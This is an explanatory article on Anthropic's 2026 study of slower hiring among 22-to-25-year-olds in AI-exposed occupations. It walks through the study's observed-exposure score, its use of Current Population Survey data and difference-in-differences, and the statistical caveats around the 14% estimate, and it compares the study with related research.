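# Slower hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed jobs: Anthropic's 2026 study and the evidence around it

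## The claim, its authors and the terms needed to follow it

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code and images on request. It came into wide use after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and economists have been looking for its effect on jobs since. Much of that work concerns people at the start of their careers. Junior office staff often spend their days on the kind of written, checkable tasks that the software handles well, and an employer can reduce their number by not replacing those who leave.

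In March 2026, the economists Massenkoff and McCrory published *Labor market impacts of AI*. They estimated that since ChatGPT's release, Americans aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in the occupations where AI use is heaviest. They described the estimate as "just barely statistically significant" and found no such fall among workers over 25. They also found no systematic increase in unemployment in the same occupations.

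### A company working paper

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory work for Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic published their working paper (the March study) on 5 March 2026. Most of it presents a new score called observed exposure, which rates an occupation by how much of its working time goes on tasks that AI could speed up and that people already bring to Claude at work. They compared workers in the top quarter of that score with the 30% of workers whose occupations score zero. They chose unemployment as the outcome to watch because they judged that it captures economic harm most directly. The hiring estimate takes up one chart and a few paragraphs near the end.

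Four outside economists, including Martha Gimbel, commented on drafts. Gimbel's own tracking of the mix of American occupations had found little change. TechInformed reported that Anthropic corrected the hiring chart on 8 March because the labels of its two lines had been swapped. Copies saved in the first three days after publication therefore show the fall in the wrong group of occupations.

The finding drew attention because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. Ten months later, Anthropic's economists reported a much smaller effect, a modest slowdown in the hiring of workers aged 22 to 25.

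The warning and the estimate do not contradict each other outright, since Amodei's window runs to 2030 and the March study covers only what had already happened. On publication day, Massenkoff told Axios (*Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector*, 2026) that economists still argue over how many American jobs were lost to Chinese imports in the early 2000s, and that AI's effect could be just as hard to see at first. Some of the coverage was more alarming than the paper. In *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, Angelo (2026) wrote that a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" absolutely could happen. Massenkoff and McCrory had used that phrase for a hypothetical doubling of unemployment in the most exposed group, from 3% to 6%, to show what size of change their method would detect, and they had not detected one.

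Anthropic's chief executive and its economists continued to disagree. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that McCrory wrote in July 2026 that newer data still showed no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers, and that he expected no such rise due to AI over the following year. Amodei had softened his forecast in May and hardened it again in June.

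### Hiring, separations, employment and unemployment

Hiring and separations are flows, counted over a month or a year, while employment and unemployment are stocks, the number of people in each position at one moment. The official US definitions of the flows come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*. Hires are all additions to a payroll during the month, including rehired staff. Separations are all departures, including quits, layoffs, dismissals, retirements, transfers to another site and deaths, so they can rise without a rise in dismissals.

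The stocks come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households. Under the definitions in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, a person who did any paid work in the survey week counts as employed. To count as unemployed, someone must have no job, have actively looked for one in the previous four weeks and be able to start work. People waiting for recall from a temporary layoff also count as unemployed, whether or not they have searched. Everyone else, including most students without jobs, is outside the labor force. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the total number of employed and unemployed people.

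Under these rules, the unemployment rate misses many people who are disappointed with their job prospects. In one of the Bureau's fictional examples, Megan works in a comic book store and spends a lunch hour interviewing for a better-paid job elsewhere. She counts as employed, and the survey's interviewers don't ask about her job search. A graduate who has never worked and is looking for a job does count as unemployed. But the survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so this graduate appears in neither of the groups that Massenkoff and McCrory compared. That is one reason they looked at hiring directly.

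Hiring can fall without layoffs or a rise in unemployment, as an invented example shows. A firm employs 100 junior bookkeepers. Every year 30% of them quit and the firm hires 30 graduates, so the number stays at 100. Then the firm buys an AI tool and hires only 24. Hiring has fallen by 20% and the firm ends the year with 94 juniors, 6% fewer than before, but nobody has been laid off. Of the six graduates it would otherwise have hired, three find work in restaurants, one keeps a shop job from student days and two enrol for a master's degree. Four are employed and two are outside the labor force, so the number of unemployed people has not changed.

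If the firm keeps hiring 24 juniors a year and losing 30% of its juniors each year, it will have about 90 of them after two years and 87 after three, and the number will eventually settle at 80. So a 20% cut in hiring takes years to become a 20% cut in employment. This matters when comparing the March study with the most similar one, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), in which three Stanford economists used records from the payroll company ADP. Its headline result is about the number of young people holding jobs, a stock, while the March study's 14% describes young people starting jobs. We therefore shouldn't expect the two percentages to match, even if both were exactly right.

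Hiring can also fall even if firms want just as many beginners. Suppose the bookkeepers grow nervous about the job market and only 24 of them leave. The firm now needs just 24 recruits to stay at 100, so hiring drops by the same 20% even though the firm uses no AI tool. This may be happening in practice. In the Stanford payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring and separation rates had both fallen since 2022, across ages and levels of AI exposure, and they warn that a change in either rate can cause a change in the other. However, the number of young workers in exposed jobs also shrank in their data, which is evidence of a real contraction.

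### Difference-in-differences, pre-trends and chance

Hiring rises and falls with the whole economy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would blame AI for any downturn that happened to follow ChatGPT. Difference-in-differences is the usual remedy. It takes two groups and two periods, and asks how the gap between the groups changed. With four invented numbers, for monthly job starts per 1,000 young people:

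| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Unexposed occupations | 50 | 45 | −5 |

Starts in exposed occupations fell by 10. Starts in unexposed occupations fell by 5, which serves as the estimate of how much exposed starts would have fallen anyway. The remaining 5 is the difference-in-differences, equal to 12.5% of the original 40. One could instead assume that both groups would have fallen by the same proportion. Unexposed starts fell by a tenth, so exposed starts would have gone from 40 to 36, and the actual 30 is 17% below that. Because the same table supports both percentages, readers have to check which kind an author is quoting.

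The second group is needed because unemployment among AI-exposed workers can rise for reasons other than AI. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) found that unemployment among the most AI-exposed fifth of workers had risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022, but it had risen at least as fast among the least exposed workers.

The method removes only what affects both groups alike. If higher interest rates hit software companies harder than restaurants, the difference stays in the estimate and looks like an effect of AI. If AI reduced hiring equally in both groups, the subtraction would cancel that effect, and Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that they would not attribute a rise in unemployment to AI if it was the same in both groups. Movement between the groups also distorts the estimate. The three would-be bookkeepers who went to work in restaurants lower the exposed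 number and raise the unexposed one, so each of them counts twice in the gap.

The comparison depends on the assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the event. Researchers cannot observe this, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. A pre-trend is a divergence that was already under way before the event. If job starts in exposed occupations had fallen from 52 to 46 to 40 in the years before ChatGPT while starts in unexposed occupations held steady, a further fall to 34 would need no new explanation. In the Stanford payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report some divergence of this kind, mostly around the pandemic, and give it as a reason for caution. Parallel movement before the event supports the assumption but cannot rule out a second cause that arrived at about the same time.

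Chance also affects the results, because the CPS surveys a sample of households and a different sample would have given a somewhat different answer. The effect is small for the national total of unemployed people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates a 90% probability that the monthly figure is within about 300,000 of what a full count would show, and the total has ranged from 7 to 15 million over a decade. Chance has a much larger effect on estimates for people aged 22 to 25 who start a job in one set of occupations in one month, because they are a tiny part of the sample.

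A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large when nothing had really changed, where "rarely" usually means less than 5% of the time. If a result only just meets that threshold, its margin of error is almost as large as the estimate itself. So if a 14% fall is barely significant, the data fit a true fall of nearly zero roughly as well as one of nearly 28%, and they fit values near 14% best.

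A marginally significant result deserves extra suspicion when researchers have tried many subgroups, because one will eventually reach significance by chance. This is less of a concern with Massenkoff and McCrory's result, since they took the 22-to-25 age band from the earlier Stanford work instead of searching for it. A significance test also accounts only for sampling chance, not for a poor comparison group or for people misreporting when they changed jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory name such misreporting as a weakness of survey data like theirs.

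### Timeline

Several shocks to hiring arrived close together, and their order bears on how much of the later slowdown AI could explain.

- In 2020 and 2021 the pandemic threw hiring into large swings. Hiring fell less in the more exposed occupations, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, probably because office work was better sheltered. By 2022 hiring and separation rates had largely recovered.
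- On 16 March 2022 the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (2022), raised its target for short-term interest rates to between 0.25% and 0.5% and announced that it expected to keep raising it. Dearer credit tends to slow hiring, and this round began eight months before ChatGPT existed, so a comparison of 2022 with later years takes in both.
- In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both the March study and the Stanford payroll study date the AI period from its release.
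- On 26 August 2025 the first version of the Stanford payroll study appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, reported a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations.
- On 5 March 2026 Anthropic published the March study, with its 14% fall in job starts.
- In August 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised their paper with data through June and put young employment in exposed jobs 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with less exposed jobs. They had changed their headline measure in the meantime. On the new measure the shortfall a year earlier was 15%, so the gap widened by four points, not six.

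## Records of AI use: how the study decides which jobs are exposed

The 14% estimate comes from comparing hiring in two groups of occupations, so it depends on the rule that assigns each occupation to a group. Massenkoff and McCrory wanted a rule based on what people already do with AI, because predictions based only on what could happen to a job have a poor record. For example, they cite a prominent attempt to list the jobs that employers could move abroad, which marked about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily.

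The study's exposure score, called observed exposure, combines a government list of the tasks in each occupation, a rating of which tasks a language model could speed up, and records of what people use Claude for.

### From task lists to a score

The task lists come from O*NET, a US government database that breaks about 800 occupations into almost 18,000 tasks. One entry for medical work reads "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies."

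The rating is theoretical exposure, or β, which Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors published in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, such as a search tool or an image reader, and 0 if the time could not be halved even with that software. Human raters and GPT-4 scored the tasks. The instructions for the top score described a model that could take in at most 2,000 words and had no information about recent events.

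β takes no account of whether anyone uses AI for the task. The drug refill task scores 1, yet Massenkoff and McCrory had not observed Claude doing it. Legal constraints, specialised software and the need for human checks can all keep people from using AI where it would work.

The March study takes its data on actual use from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets on Claude that Anthropic began in February 2025. Software matches each conversation in a sample to the O*NET task it most resembles. Claude also answers questions about each conversation, including whether it was for work, education or personal use. The study uses samples from August and November 2025. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) counts 1.9 million queries in the August sample, which covers one week of use worldwide. About half came from the Claude app and half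 from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

Anthropic matches each conversation to a job task by its content. If a café owner asks Claude to fix the formulas in a payroll spreadsheet, the conversation counts towards a task in an office job. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its June report on the Index that it cannot conclusively identify users' jobs.

Each conversation also gets a label for how the person worked with Claude. Use is automated if the user gives an instruction and takes the result ("translate this document") or adds only small corrections along the way. It is augmentative if the user asks Claude to check their work, asks it to explain something, or develops a piece of work with it over several rounds. Steele and Cruz report that about 40% of queries in the app and 70% of those through the API were automated in the August data. Massenkoff and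 McCrory give automated use twice the weight of augmentative use because they expect it to predict effects on jobs better.

Steele and Cruz report the formula for a single task as follows:

- The score is 0 if β is below 0.5, or if the task accounts for less than 0.0025% of Claude traffic, which is 100 queries.
- Otherwise the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × the automated share of the task's queries.

An occupation's observed exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time that workers spend on each task. Take an invented claims clerk with three tasks, and suppose for simplicity that people use Claude for each task in only one way:

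| Task | Share of time | Use of Claude | Task score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering claims | 50% | All automated | 1 | 0.50 |
| Writing letters | 30% | All augmentative | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Visiting claimants | 20% | Below the threshold | 0 | 0 |
| **Observed exposure** | | | | **65%** |

Real tasks mix the two kinds of use. If 60% of the queries about entering claims were automated, that task would score 0.8. If 20% of the queries about letters were automated, that task would score 0.6. The clerk's exposure would then be 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58, or 58%.

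Neither figure means that Claude does most of the clerk's work. A task that just reaches 100 queries scores as high as one with 100,000 if the automated share is the same, and every task over the threshold gets at least half credit. So the score measures how much of a job consists of tasks that some people use Claude for at work, not how many clerks use it. The formula also leaves out how well Claude did the task, although Anthropic had reported in January 2026 that job exposure looks different when success rates are included.

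The time shares are estimates too. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) reports that McCrory and Alex Tamkin, in earlier work that the March study cites, produced such shares by asking a language model how workers divide their time. Weighting tasks by time can matter a lot for a single job. The same paper classes 37% of an actuary's tasks as highly exposed, but estimates that those tasks take up 89% of the actuary's time. The choice of weighting seems to matter less across all occupations, since Steele and Cruz note that Massenkoff and McCrory found that it made little difference to their estimates.

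### The ranking

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives are second, because businesses increasingly send the main tasks of that job to Claude through the API, and data entry keyers are third, at 67%. Financial analysts are also among the most exposed.

These scores are well above the average of 8% across the 872 occupations that Steele and Cruz could compare. In the August sample, about 85% of O*NET tasks had no Claude queries. The lowest-scoring occupations, in which no task passed the test, employ 30% of American workers. They include cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders and dishwashers.

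Even for computer and mathematical occupations as a group, theoretical exposure is 94% while observed exposure is 33%. Massenkoff and McCrory conclude that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability. But part of this gap comes from their weights. If people used Claude for every theoretically feasible task in these occupations, but only for augmentation, observed exposure would be only about 47%.

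Software tops the list partly because programmers started using Claude early and used it heavily. But most workers in the most exposed group must be in other fields, such as customer service, clerical work and finance, so the March study's hiring result may not be mainly about the software industry. Computer and mathematical occupations make up only 3.4% of American employment, while the most exposed group contains a quarter of all workers. Even if every worker in those occupations belonged to the group, they would be about one in seven of its members.

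### Two very different groups of workers

The hiring comparison leaves out the middle group, about 45% of workers, who fall between the most exposed and the unexposed. Massenkoff and McCrory chose the extremes because they expect any effect of AI to reach the most exposed workers first. In their unemployment analysis, they also varied the cutoff for the exposed group from the top half to the top 5%, and found no rise in unemployment at any cutoff.

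A drawback of comparing the most and least exposed workers is that the two groups differ in many ways besides exposure. Using the Current Population Survey for August to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, Massenkoff and McCrory found that the most exposed group earned 47% more on average. In that group, 17.4% had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the least exposed. Its members were also 16 percentage points more likely to be women, 11 points more likely to be white and almost twice as likely to be Asian.

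This makes it harder to assume that the groups would have moved in parallel without AI, since lifeguards and financial analysts work for very different kinds of employer. During the pandemic, for example, unemployment rose much more in the unexposed group. Comparing high-scoring office jobs with middle-scoring ones would remove more of these differences, but the contrast in AI use would be smaller.

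### One company's users

Observed exposure uses data only from Claude, whose users don't represent the workforce as a whole. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) found that computer and mathematical work accounts for 32% of conversations in the consumer product and 52% in the business channel, roughly ten and fifteen times its share of employment. Food preparation accounts for 8.8% of jobs but 0.7% of conversations.

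Yin and Ogut estimated the link between exposure and employment ten times, changing only the usage data behind the exposure score. Replacing Claude's consumer data with its business data reversed the sign of the estimate in every release they could check. When they reweighted the Claude-based score to match the mix of American jobs, the estimate shrank by 93% and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

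Those results do not directly apply to the March study. Yin and Ogut rebuilt the score from each occupation's share of conversations, so the more programmers talked to Claude, the higher programming scored. In the formula that Steele and Cruz report, use beyond the hundredth query does not raise the score, but who uses Claude still affects whether a task reaches that threshold. A task from an occupation whose members rarely use Claude is less likely to reach 100 queries, and a task that people mostly do with ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot may never reach it. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a separate attempt to build an exposure index, treats Claude records as a useful but imperfect signal, since low use can also reflect slow adoption or use of another product.

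People seem to use ChatGPT and Claude differently. Steele and Cruz found that people at work use ChatGPT especially often to make decisions and to get or interpret information, while they also use Claude often for advising and teaching. Steele and Cruz could not recalculate the March study's scores using data from both products, because the public figures on ChatGPT cover only 41 broad activities, not individual tasks.

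Such errors probably matter most in the middle of the ranking and around the cutoffs. No chatbot's records are likely to put dishwashers near the top or programmers near the bottom, but an office job whose workers prefer ChatGPT could easily be left out of the top quarter.

### Ratings from 2023 and usage from 2025

The two main inputs date from different years, and neither date is ideal. β reflects what language models could do in early 2023. About 44% of tasks have a β of 0, so they score zero no matter how often people now use Claude for them. This has done little harm so far, since those tasks account for only 3% of Claude use, while tasks with a β of 1 account for 68%. Massenkoff and McCrory still suggest updating the ratings.

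The more serious problem is that the March study uses the tasks people gave Claude in late 2025 to sort job starts from 2022 onwards. In early 2023 hardly any firm had built a language model into its customer service, yet the study counts customer service jobs started then as exposed. If AI does reduce hiring, including those early months makes the average effect smaller than the current one.

The late date could also exaggerate the effect. Suppose a firm stops hiring junior analysts in 2023 because credit has become expensive, and the remaining analysts later use Claude for the juniors' work. By 2025 the occupation counts as exposed in the usage records, and AI appears to have caused the fall in hiring that actually led to its use. Theoretical exposure is much less open to this problem, because the raters judged occupations before most firms had time to react.

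Yin and Ogut found that the date of the data release can change the results. With the earliest release of Claude's consumer data, they estimated that one standard deviation more exposure (a typical difference between occupations) lowered employment by 0.12 percentage points. With the latest release, the same calculation gave 0.22 points.

### Checks on the ranking

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that they made judgment calls at every step, such as how many queries count as significant use and how much extra weight to give automated use. When they recalculated the scores under many alternatives, the occupations came out in nearly the same order each time, with rank correlations they call "exceedingly high."

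This is a good answer to doubts about the half weight for augmentative use, since the hiring comparison depends on an occupation's rank and not on its exact score. It is a weaker answer to doubts about the data, because every alternative Steele and Cruz list uses the same records, and a bias in who uses Claude would affect all of them. They add that the scores are somewhat sensitive to whether the calculation uses individual tasks or broader activities.

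In April 2026 Anthropic began asking Claude users how much of their own work AI could do entirely by itself, and it analyzed responses from about 9,700 of them. People in occupations with higher observed exposure reported higher shares, which supports the ranking. Respondents also generally reported a higher share than their occupation's score, so the scores may be too low. But they were regular Claude users, about 30% of them in computer and mathematical jobs, and they probably know more uses for AI than their colleagues do.

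Massenkoff and McCrory also compared their scores with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. An occupation's projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure. At that rate, an occupation with the programmers' score of 75% would be projected to grow 4.5 points less over the decade than one with a score of zero. Theoretical exposure alone shows no such link, which suggests that the usage records add information.

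Massenkoff and McCrory call the relationship slight. It is also limited evidence because the projections are only forecasts. They write that official forecasts have added little to what extending past trends would predict. In Yin and Ogut's reconstruction, the relationship shrank by 45% when they replaced the mix of occupations among Claude's users with the mix in the workforce.

### No sign of new scores since March 2026

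Massenkoff and McCrory published the scores for every task and occupation and planned to add new usage data. Anthropic has since released more usage data but appears not to have revised the scores. Its June 2026 report still compared the survey answers with the existing measure. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, November 2026) also used the March release, with its usage data from August and November 2025. The robot exposure index in Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) is a separate measure of how well machines can do physical tasks.

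New scores could be quite different. Anthropic reported in June that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that Claude does on its own, and that its newest users bring it work from lower-paid occupations. Both changes would tend to raise observed exposure, and the second could move some occupations out of the unexposed group. Anthropic has also replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling, so part of any change in the scores would come from the new method. Other researchers already use the Index's data for their own estimates, including those in the Stanford payroll study.

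## The household survey: the 14% fall in new job starts

The exposure scores only sort occupations into groups, so Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey (CPS) for data on hiring. They first looked for a rise in unemployment, then counted how often young people started new jobs.

### Unemployment in the exposed occupations

The CPS and the O*NET task lists use different occupation codes, so Massenkoff and McCrory matched them with a conversion table published by two other economists. They then compared unemployment rates for people whose last job was in the most exposed group and people whose last job was in the unexposed group. The two rates have moved similarly since the pandemic. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment among exposed workers has risen slightly relative to unemployment among unexposed workers, but the change is too small to distinguish from zero.

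The unemployment rate for workers aged 22 to 25 in the exposed occupations was flat too. Massenkoff and McCrory also replaced the survey answers with Department of Labor data on people claiming unemployment benefits, and again found no clear effect.

A finding of no effect is useful only if the method could have detected one. From their margin of error, Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they would have noticed if unemployment had risen by about 1 percentage point more in the most exposed group than in the unexposed group. The most exposed group contains a quarter of all workers, so a rise of that size would add about a quarter of a point to the national rate. In an extreme case they also consider, where every worker in the most exposed tenth of jobs is laid off, unemployment would rise from 3% to 43% in the most exposed group and from 4% to 13% nationally.

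The flat line therefore rules out mass layoffs, but not a smaller loss of entry-level jobs. Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used the same survey to estimate the size of that loss in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*. They calculate that even if the whole fall in young people's employment in highly exposed occupations had turned into unemployment, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022. Massenkoff and McCrory's test could easily miss a rise that small. Their separate test for young workers must be even less sensitive, because it uses far fewer people.

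### Why they counted job starts

The CPS classifies unemployed people by their last job, so it can also put them in the wrong group. Atkinson and Yamco give the example of a computer science graduate who never gets a programming job because of AI. If the graduate last worked as a bartender, the survey records an unemployed bartender, and bartenders are in the unexposed group. Counting the graduate there makes the exposed group look slightly better by comparison.

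The comparison excludes graduates who have never worked or who have stopped looking. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore counted job starts, which let them classify young people by the occupation they entered instead of the one they had left.

### Interviewing the same households again

The CPS interviews the same households repeatedly, so it can show who has started a job. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Population Survey* handbook, each household takes part for four consecutive months, is out for eight, then returns for four more. New households replace departing ones every month, so about three quarters of one month's sample is also in the next month's.

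At the first interview, usually in person, the interviewer lists everyone who lives at the address. Most later interviews are by telephone. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the interviewer asks each time about the work and job search of every household member aged 15 or over during one week, usually the one that includes the 12th of the month. One person normally answers for the whole household.

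To follow a person over time, researchers have to link that person's survey records. *Linking and the CPS*, a guide from IPUMS CPS, a project that supplies the survey data to researchers, describes how to do this with identification numbers for households and people. The strictest version accepts a match only if sex and race stay the same and age changes as expected. These checks matter because the people living at an address can change. If a 24-year-old cook moves out and a 31-year-old accountant moves in, linking their records by mistake would make them look like one person who changed occupations.

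Massenkoff and McCrory count a job start when someone aged 22 to 25 reports a job that he or she did not have the month before. The occupation of the new job decides which group the start belongs to. Here is how the count would treat Dana, an invented 23-year-old whose household joins the survey in January:

| Month | Dana's situation | What it adds to the count |
|---|---|---|
| January | Student without a job | Nothing |
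| February | Starts as a bartender | One start, unexposed group |
| March | Still at the bar | Nothing |
| April | Starts in customer service | One start, most exposed group |
| May to December | Household not interviewed | Nothing |

If Dana becomes a financial analyst in June, the count misses the new job because it compares interviews from consecutive months, and Dana has none in May or June. Each person has at most two runs of four monthly interviews, and each run allows three comparisons, so a person provides at most six in the 16 months between the first interview and the last. If Dana takes a job in the middle 45% of the exposure ranking, the start is counted in neither group.

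The results are percentages of young workers, not of jobs. A monthly rate of 2% means 20 in every 1,000 young workers started a job in that group of occupations that month.

### The result

Young people's job starts in the unexposed occupations held steady at about 2% a month, while the rate in the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Apart from large swings in 2020 and 2021, the two rates visibly diverge only in 2024. Averaging over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, Massenkoff and McCrory found that the rate in the exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. The drop is barely statistically significant, and they found no such decrease among workers over 25.

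The upper panel of Figure 7 in the paper shows the rates of new job starts in exposed and unexposed occupations, and the lower panel tracks the gap between them using difference-in-differences. This method subtracts the change in the unexposed rate, which was very small, so the 14% should be close to the simple fall in the exposed rate.

Massenkoff and McCrory write that the result "may provide some signal" of AI's early effects. They add that it echoes the Stanford payroll study, which they say found a 6% to 16% fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations. The slowdown seems to have continued. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory wrote in July 2026 that hiring of young workers in highly exposed roles had softened over the past year.

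The timing fits a gradual effect of AI better than a sudden one. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the lines stayed together for another year or so. Firms need time to adopt new software and rethink hiring, so a delay is plausible. But with that delay, anything else that began to affect office hiring in 2023 or 2024 could have produced the same chart.

### Two figures for two periods

It is tempting to combine the half point and the 14%. The Decoder, a news site, did so when it wrote that the half-point drop "amounts to" a 14% decline over the period. If half a point were 14% of the starting rate, that rate would have been about 3.6% a month. But the half point describes how far the rate had fallen once the lines parted, while the 14% is an average that includes the months before they did. These invented rates are consistent with both figures:

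| Year | Monthly starts in the most exposed occupations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.00% |
| 2023 | 1.95% |
| 2024 | 1.70% |
| 2025 | 1.50% |

In this example, the rate starts at 2% in 2022, rather than 3.6%, and is half a point lower by 2025, as in the March study. That is a fall of 25%, but the average for 2023 to 2025 is 1.72%, which is only 14% below 2022. If the real series has this shape, the 14% figure understates how far hiring had fallen by 2025.

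To turn the 14% into people, one has to assume a starting rate. For 1,000 young workers followed over a year, the results are:

| Assumed monthly rate in 2022 | Starts in a year | Starts after a 14% fall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 180 | 155 | 25 |
| 2% | 240 | 206 | 34 |
| 3% | 360 | 310 | 50 |

At the middle rate, the 1,000 young workers would start about three fewer AI-exposed jobs a month. The margin of error runs from almost no missing starts to about 5.6 a month, or 67 a year. The number of missing starts is not the number of people left without work, because some people start two jobs in a year and others who miss out on an exposed job find something else.

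### Where the missing recruits may be

Massenkoff and McCrory say the young people who were not hired may be staying in their existing jobs, taking different jobs or returning to school. None of these would count as unemployment or explain why hiring fell. A graduate might go back to university because AI has taken over the junior work at a bank, or because high interest rates have made the bank cautious about hiring, and the survey would record the same thing in both cases.

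The explanation that depends least on AI is that workers are staying in their jobs. Like the nervous bookkeepers in the earlier example, workers who stay leave no vacancies for beginners. But for this to explain the fall, job changes would have to have slowed more in offices than in kitchens and bars, because an equal slowdown would also have lowered the rate of new job starts in unexposed jobs.

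Job starts in unexposed occupations stayed at about 2%, which is some evidence against a large shift into that work. If many would-be analysts and programmers had become cooks or bartenders, the rate should have risen. But they may have taken jobs that other young people would have filled, or gone into occupations in the middle of the ranking. A rise in job starts in that middle group would suggest that young people had changed direction without losing out on work altogether.

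The CPS would normally help test the third possibility, because it includes extra questions about education every October. But a government shutdown stopped all CPS interviews in October 2025. In *A Missing Piece*, Rodgers is confident that nobody collected the education data that year.

### Job changes that the survey gets wrong

Massenkoff and McCrory warn about misreported job changes, citing *Measuring Employer-to-Employer Reallocation* (Fujita, Moscarini and Postel-Vinay, 2024), which found that the CPS had been missing many moves from one employer to another.

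When someone had a job in the previous month, the interviewer names that employer and asks whether the person still works there. One member of a household answers for everyone in it, and it may be a different member each month, according to the Philadelphia Fed's summary of the research. A flatmate who answers in May could therefore learn where another flatmate was working in April. Since 2008 people have been able to opt out for privacy reasons, and the Roosevelt Institute's *What the Resurgence in Employer-to-Employer Transitions Tells Us about Today’s Labor Market* reports that almost 10% of eligible people have no answer.

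Fujita and colleagues found that the missing answers were related to how likely people were to change employers, and that the gaps made job changes look rarer than they were. In the uncorrected data, moves between employers fell sharply from 2007 and never fully recovered, which some researchers took as a sign that the American labor market had become less dynamic. After Fujita and colleagues filled in the missing answers with a statistical model, there was no downward trend after 2000.

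An error of this kind would distort the March study's 14% figure only if it had grown faster since 2022 among people entering exposed jobs than among those entering other jobs. The older episode gives no evidence that it has, but it does show that a change in how survey interviews are done can look like a change in hiring.

People who move house may be a bigger problem at this age. The survey samples addresses, and Rodgers notes that interviewers do not follow anyone who leaves. A graduate who moves from a parent's house to another city for a first job therefore disappears from the linked records just as the job begins. This is probably more common among new financial analysts than among new dishwashers, so the survey is likely to undercount starts especially in exposed jobs. The undercount lowers the measured rate in every year, but it would create a false decline only if the share of recruits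 who move had risen. That is hard to rule out, given the changes in remote work since the pandemic.

The survey has also been losing participants. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* puts the response rate for November 2025 at 64.0%, the lowest on record, after an average of 68.4% in the previous 12 months. Because the October interviews are missing, September can't be compared with October, or October with November, so the series lacks two months of job starts.

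### How few people the estimate depends on

A rough calculation shows why the result is so close to the limit. In 2018, the Bureau of Labor Statistics got answers about roughly 105,000 people a month, and about 87% of eligible households took part. At a 68% response rate, that would be about 82,000 people. Perhaps one in fifteen, or about 5,500, are aged 22 to 25, and about 4,000 of those would have a record for the month before. If 2% of the 4,000 start a job in an exposed occupation, that month's national estimate depends on 80 people.

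A 14% fall would reduce the 80 to 69. But chance alone typically moves a count of 80 up or down by about 9, so a single month's count is almost no evidence of such a fall. Atkinson and Yamco handle the same problem by averaging over 12 months.

Massenkoff and McCrory's estimate averages over a longer period, so it is much less noisy. With the same rough numbers, comparing one baseline year with three later years in both groups gives a margin of error of about 10%. The true margin must be wider, because the survey selects homes in clusters and neighbors tend to resemble each other, so it is unsurprising that a 14% fall only just reached significance. Most of the uncertainty comes from 2022, because that one year supplies the whole baseline, and new data cannot make the baseline more precise.

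Estimates this imprecise also tend to overstate the true effect when they reach statistical significance. If hiring had really fallen by 7%, the estimate would have been significant only if chance had roughly doubled it. The true fall is therefore somewhat more likely to be below 14% than above it.

### One baseline year and one age group

Hiring conditions were unusual in 2022, when employers were still recovering from the pandemic and interest rates had begun to rise. If firms hired exceptionally large numbers of young office workers that year, part of the later fall was a return to normal. A comparison with 2016 to 2019 would be a good check.

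Atkinson and Yamco tracked how quickly unemployed people found work. In most of their groups, the rate rose considerably during the 2022 recovery before it fell. The exception was young people entering the most exposed occupations. This is some evidence that the 14% fall was not just a return to normal after a hiring boom, although Atkinson and Yamco used slightly different ages, a broader set of exposed occupations and only people who were already unemployed.

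The 14% fall was also the only significant result in Massenkoff and McCrory's five tests, which covered unemployment among all workers and among the young, benefit claims, and job starts among the young and among people over 25. If AI had no effect, five independent tests would still produce at least one falsely significant result 23% of the time. These tests overlap, and the age band came from the Stanford payroll study, so the risk of a fluke is probably lower.

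The survey shows no similar fall among workers over 25. The sample includes many more of them, so chance is less likely to have hidden one. A general slump in office work would probably have affected the hiring of experienced workers too. But cautious employers often cut trainee posts first, so AI is not the only possible explanation for the difference between age groups.

### The corrected chart and the press coverage

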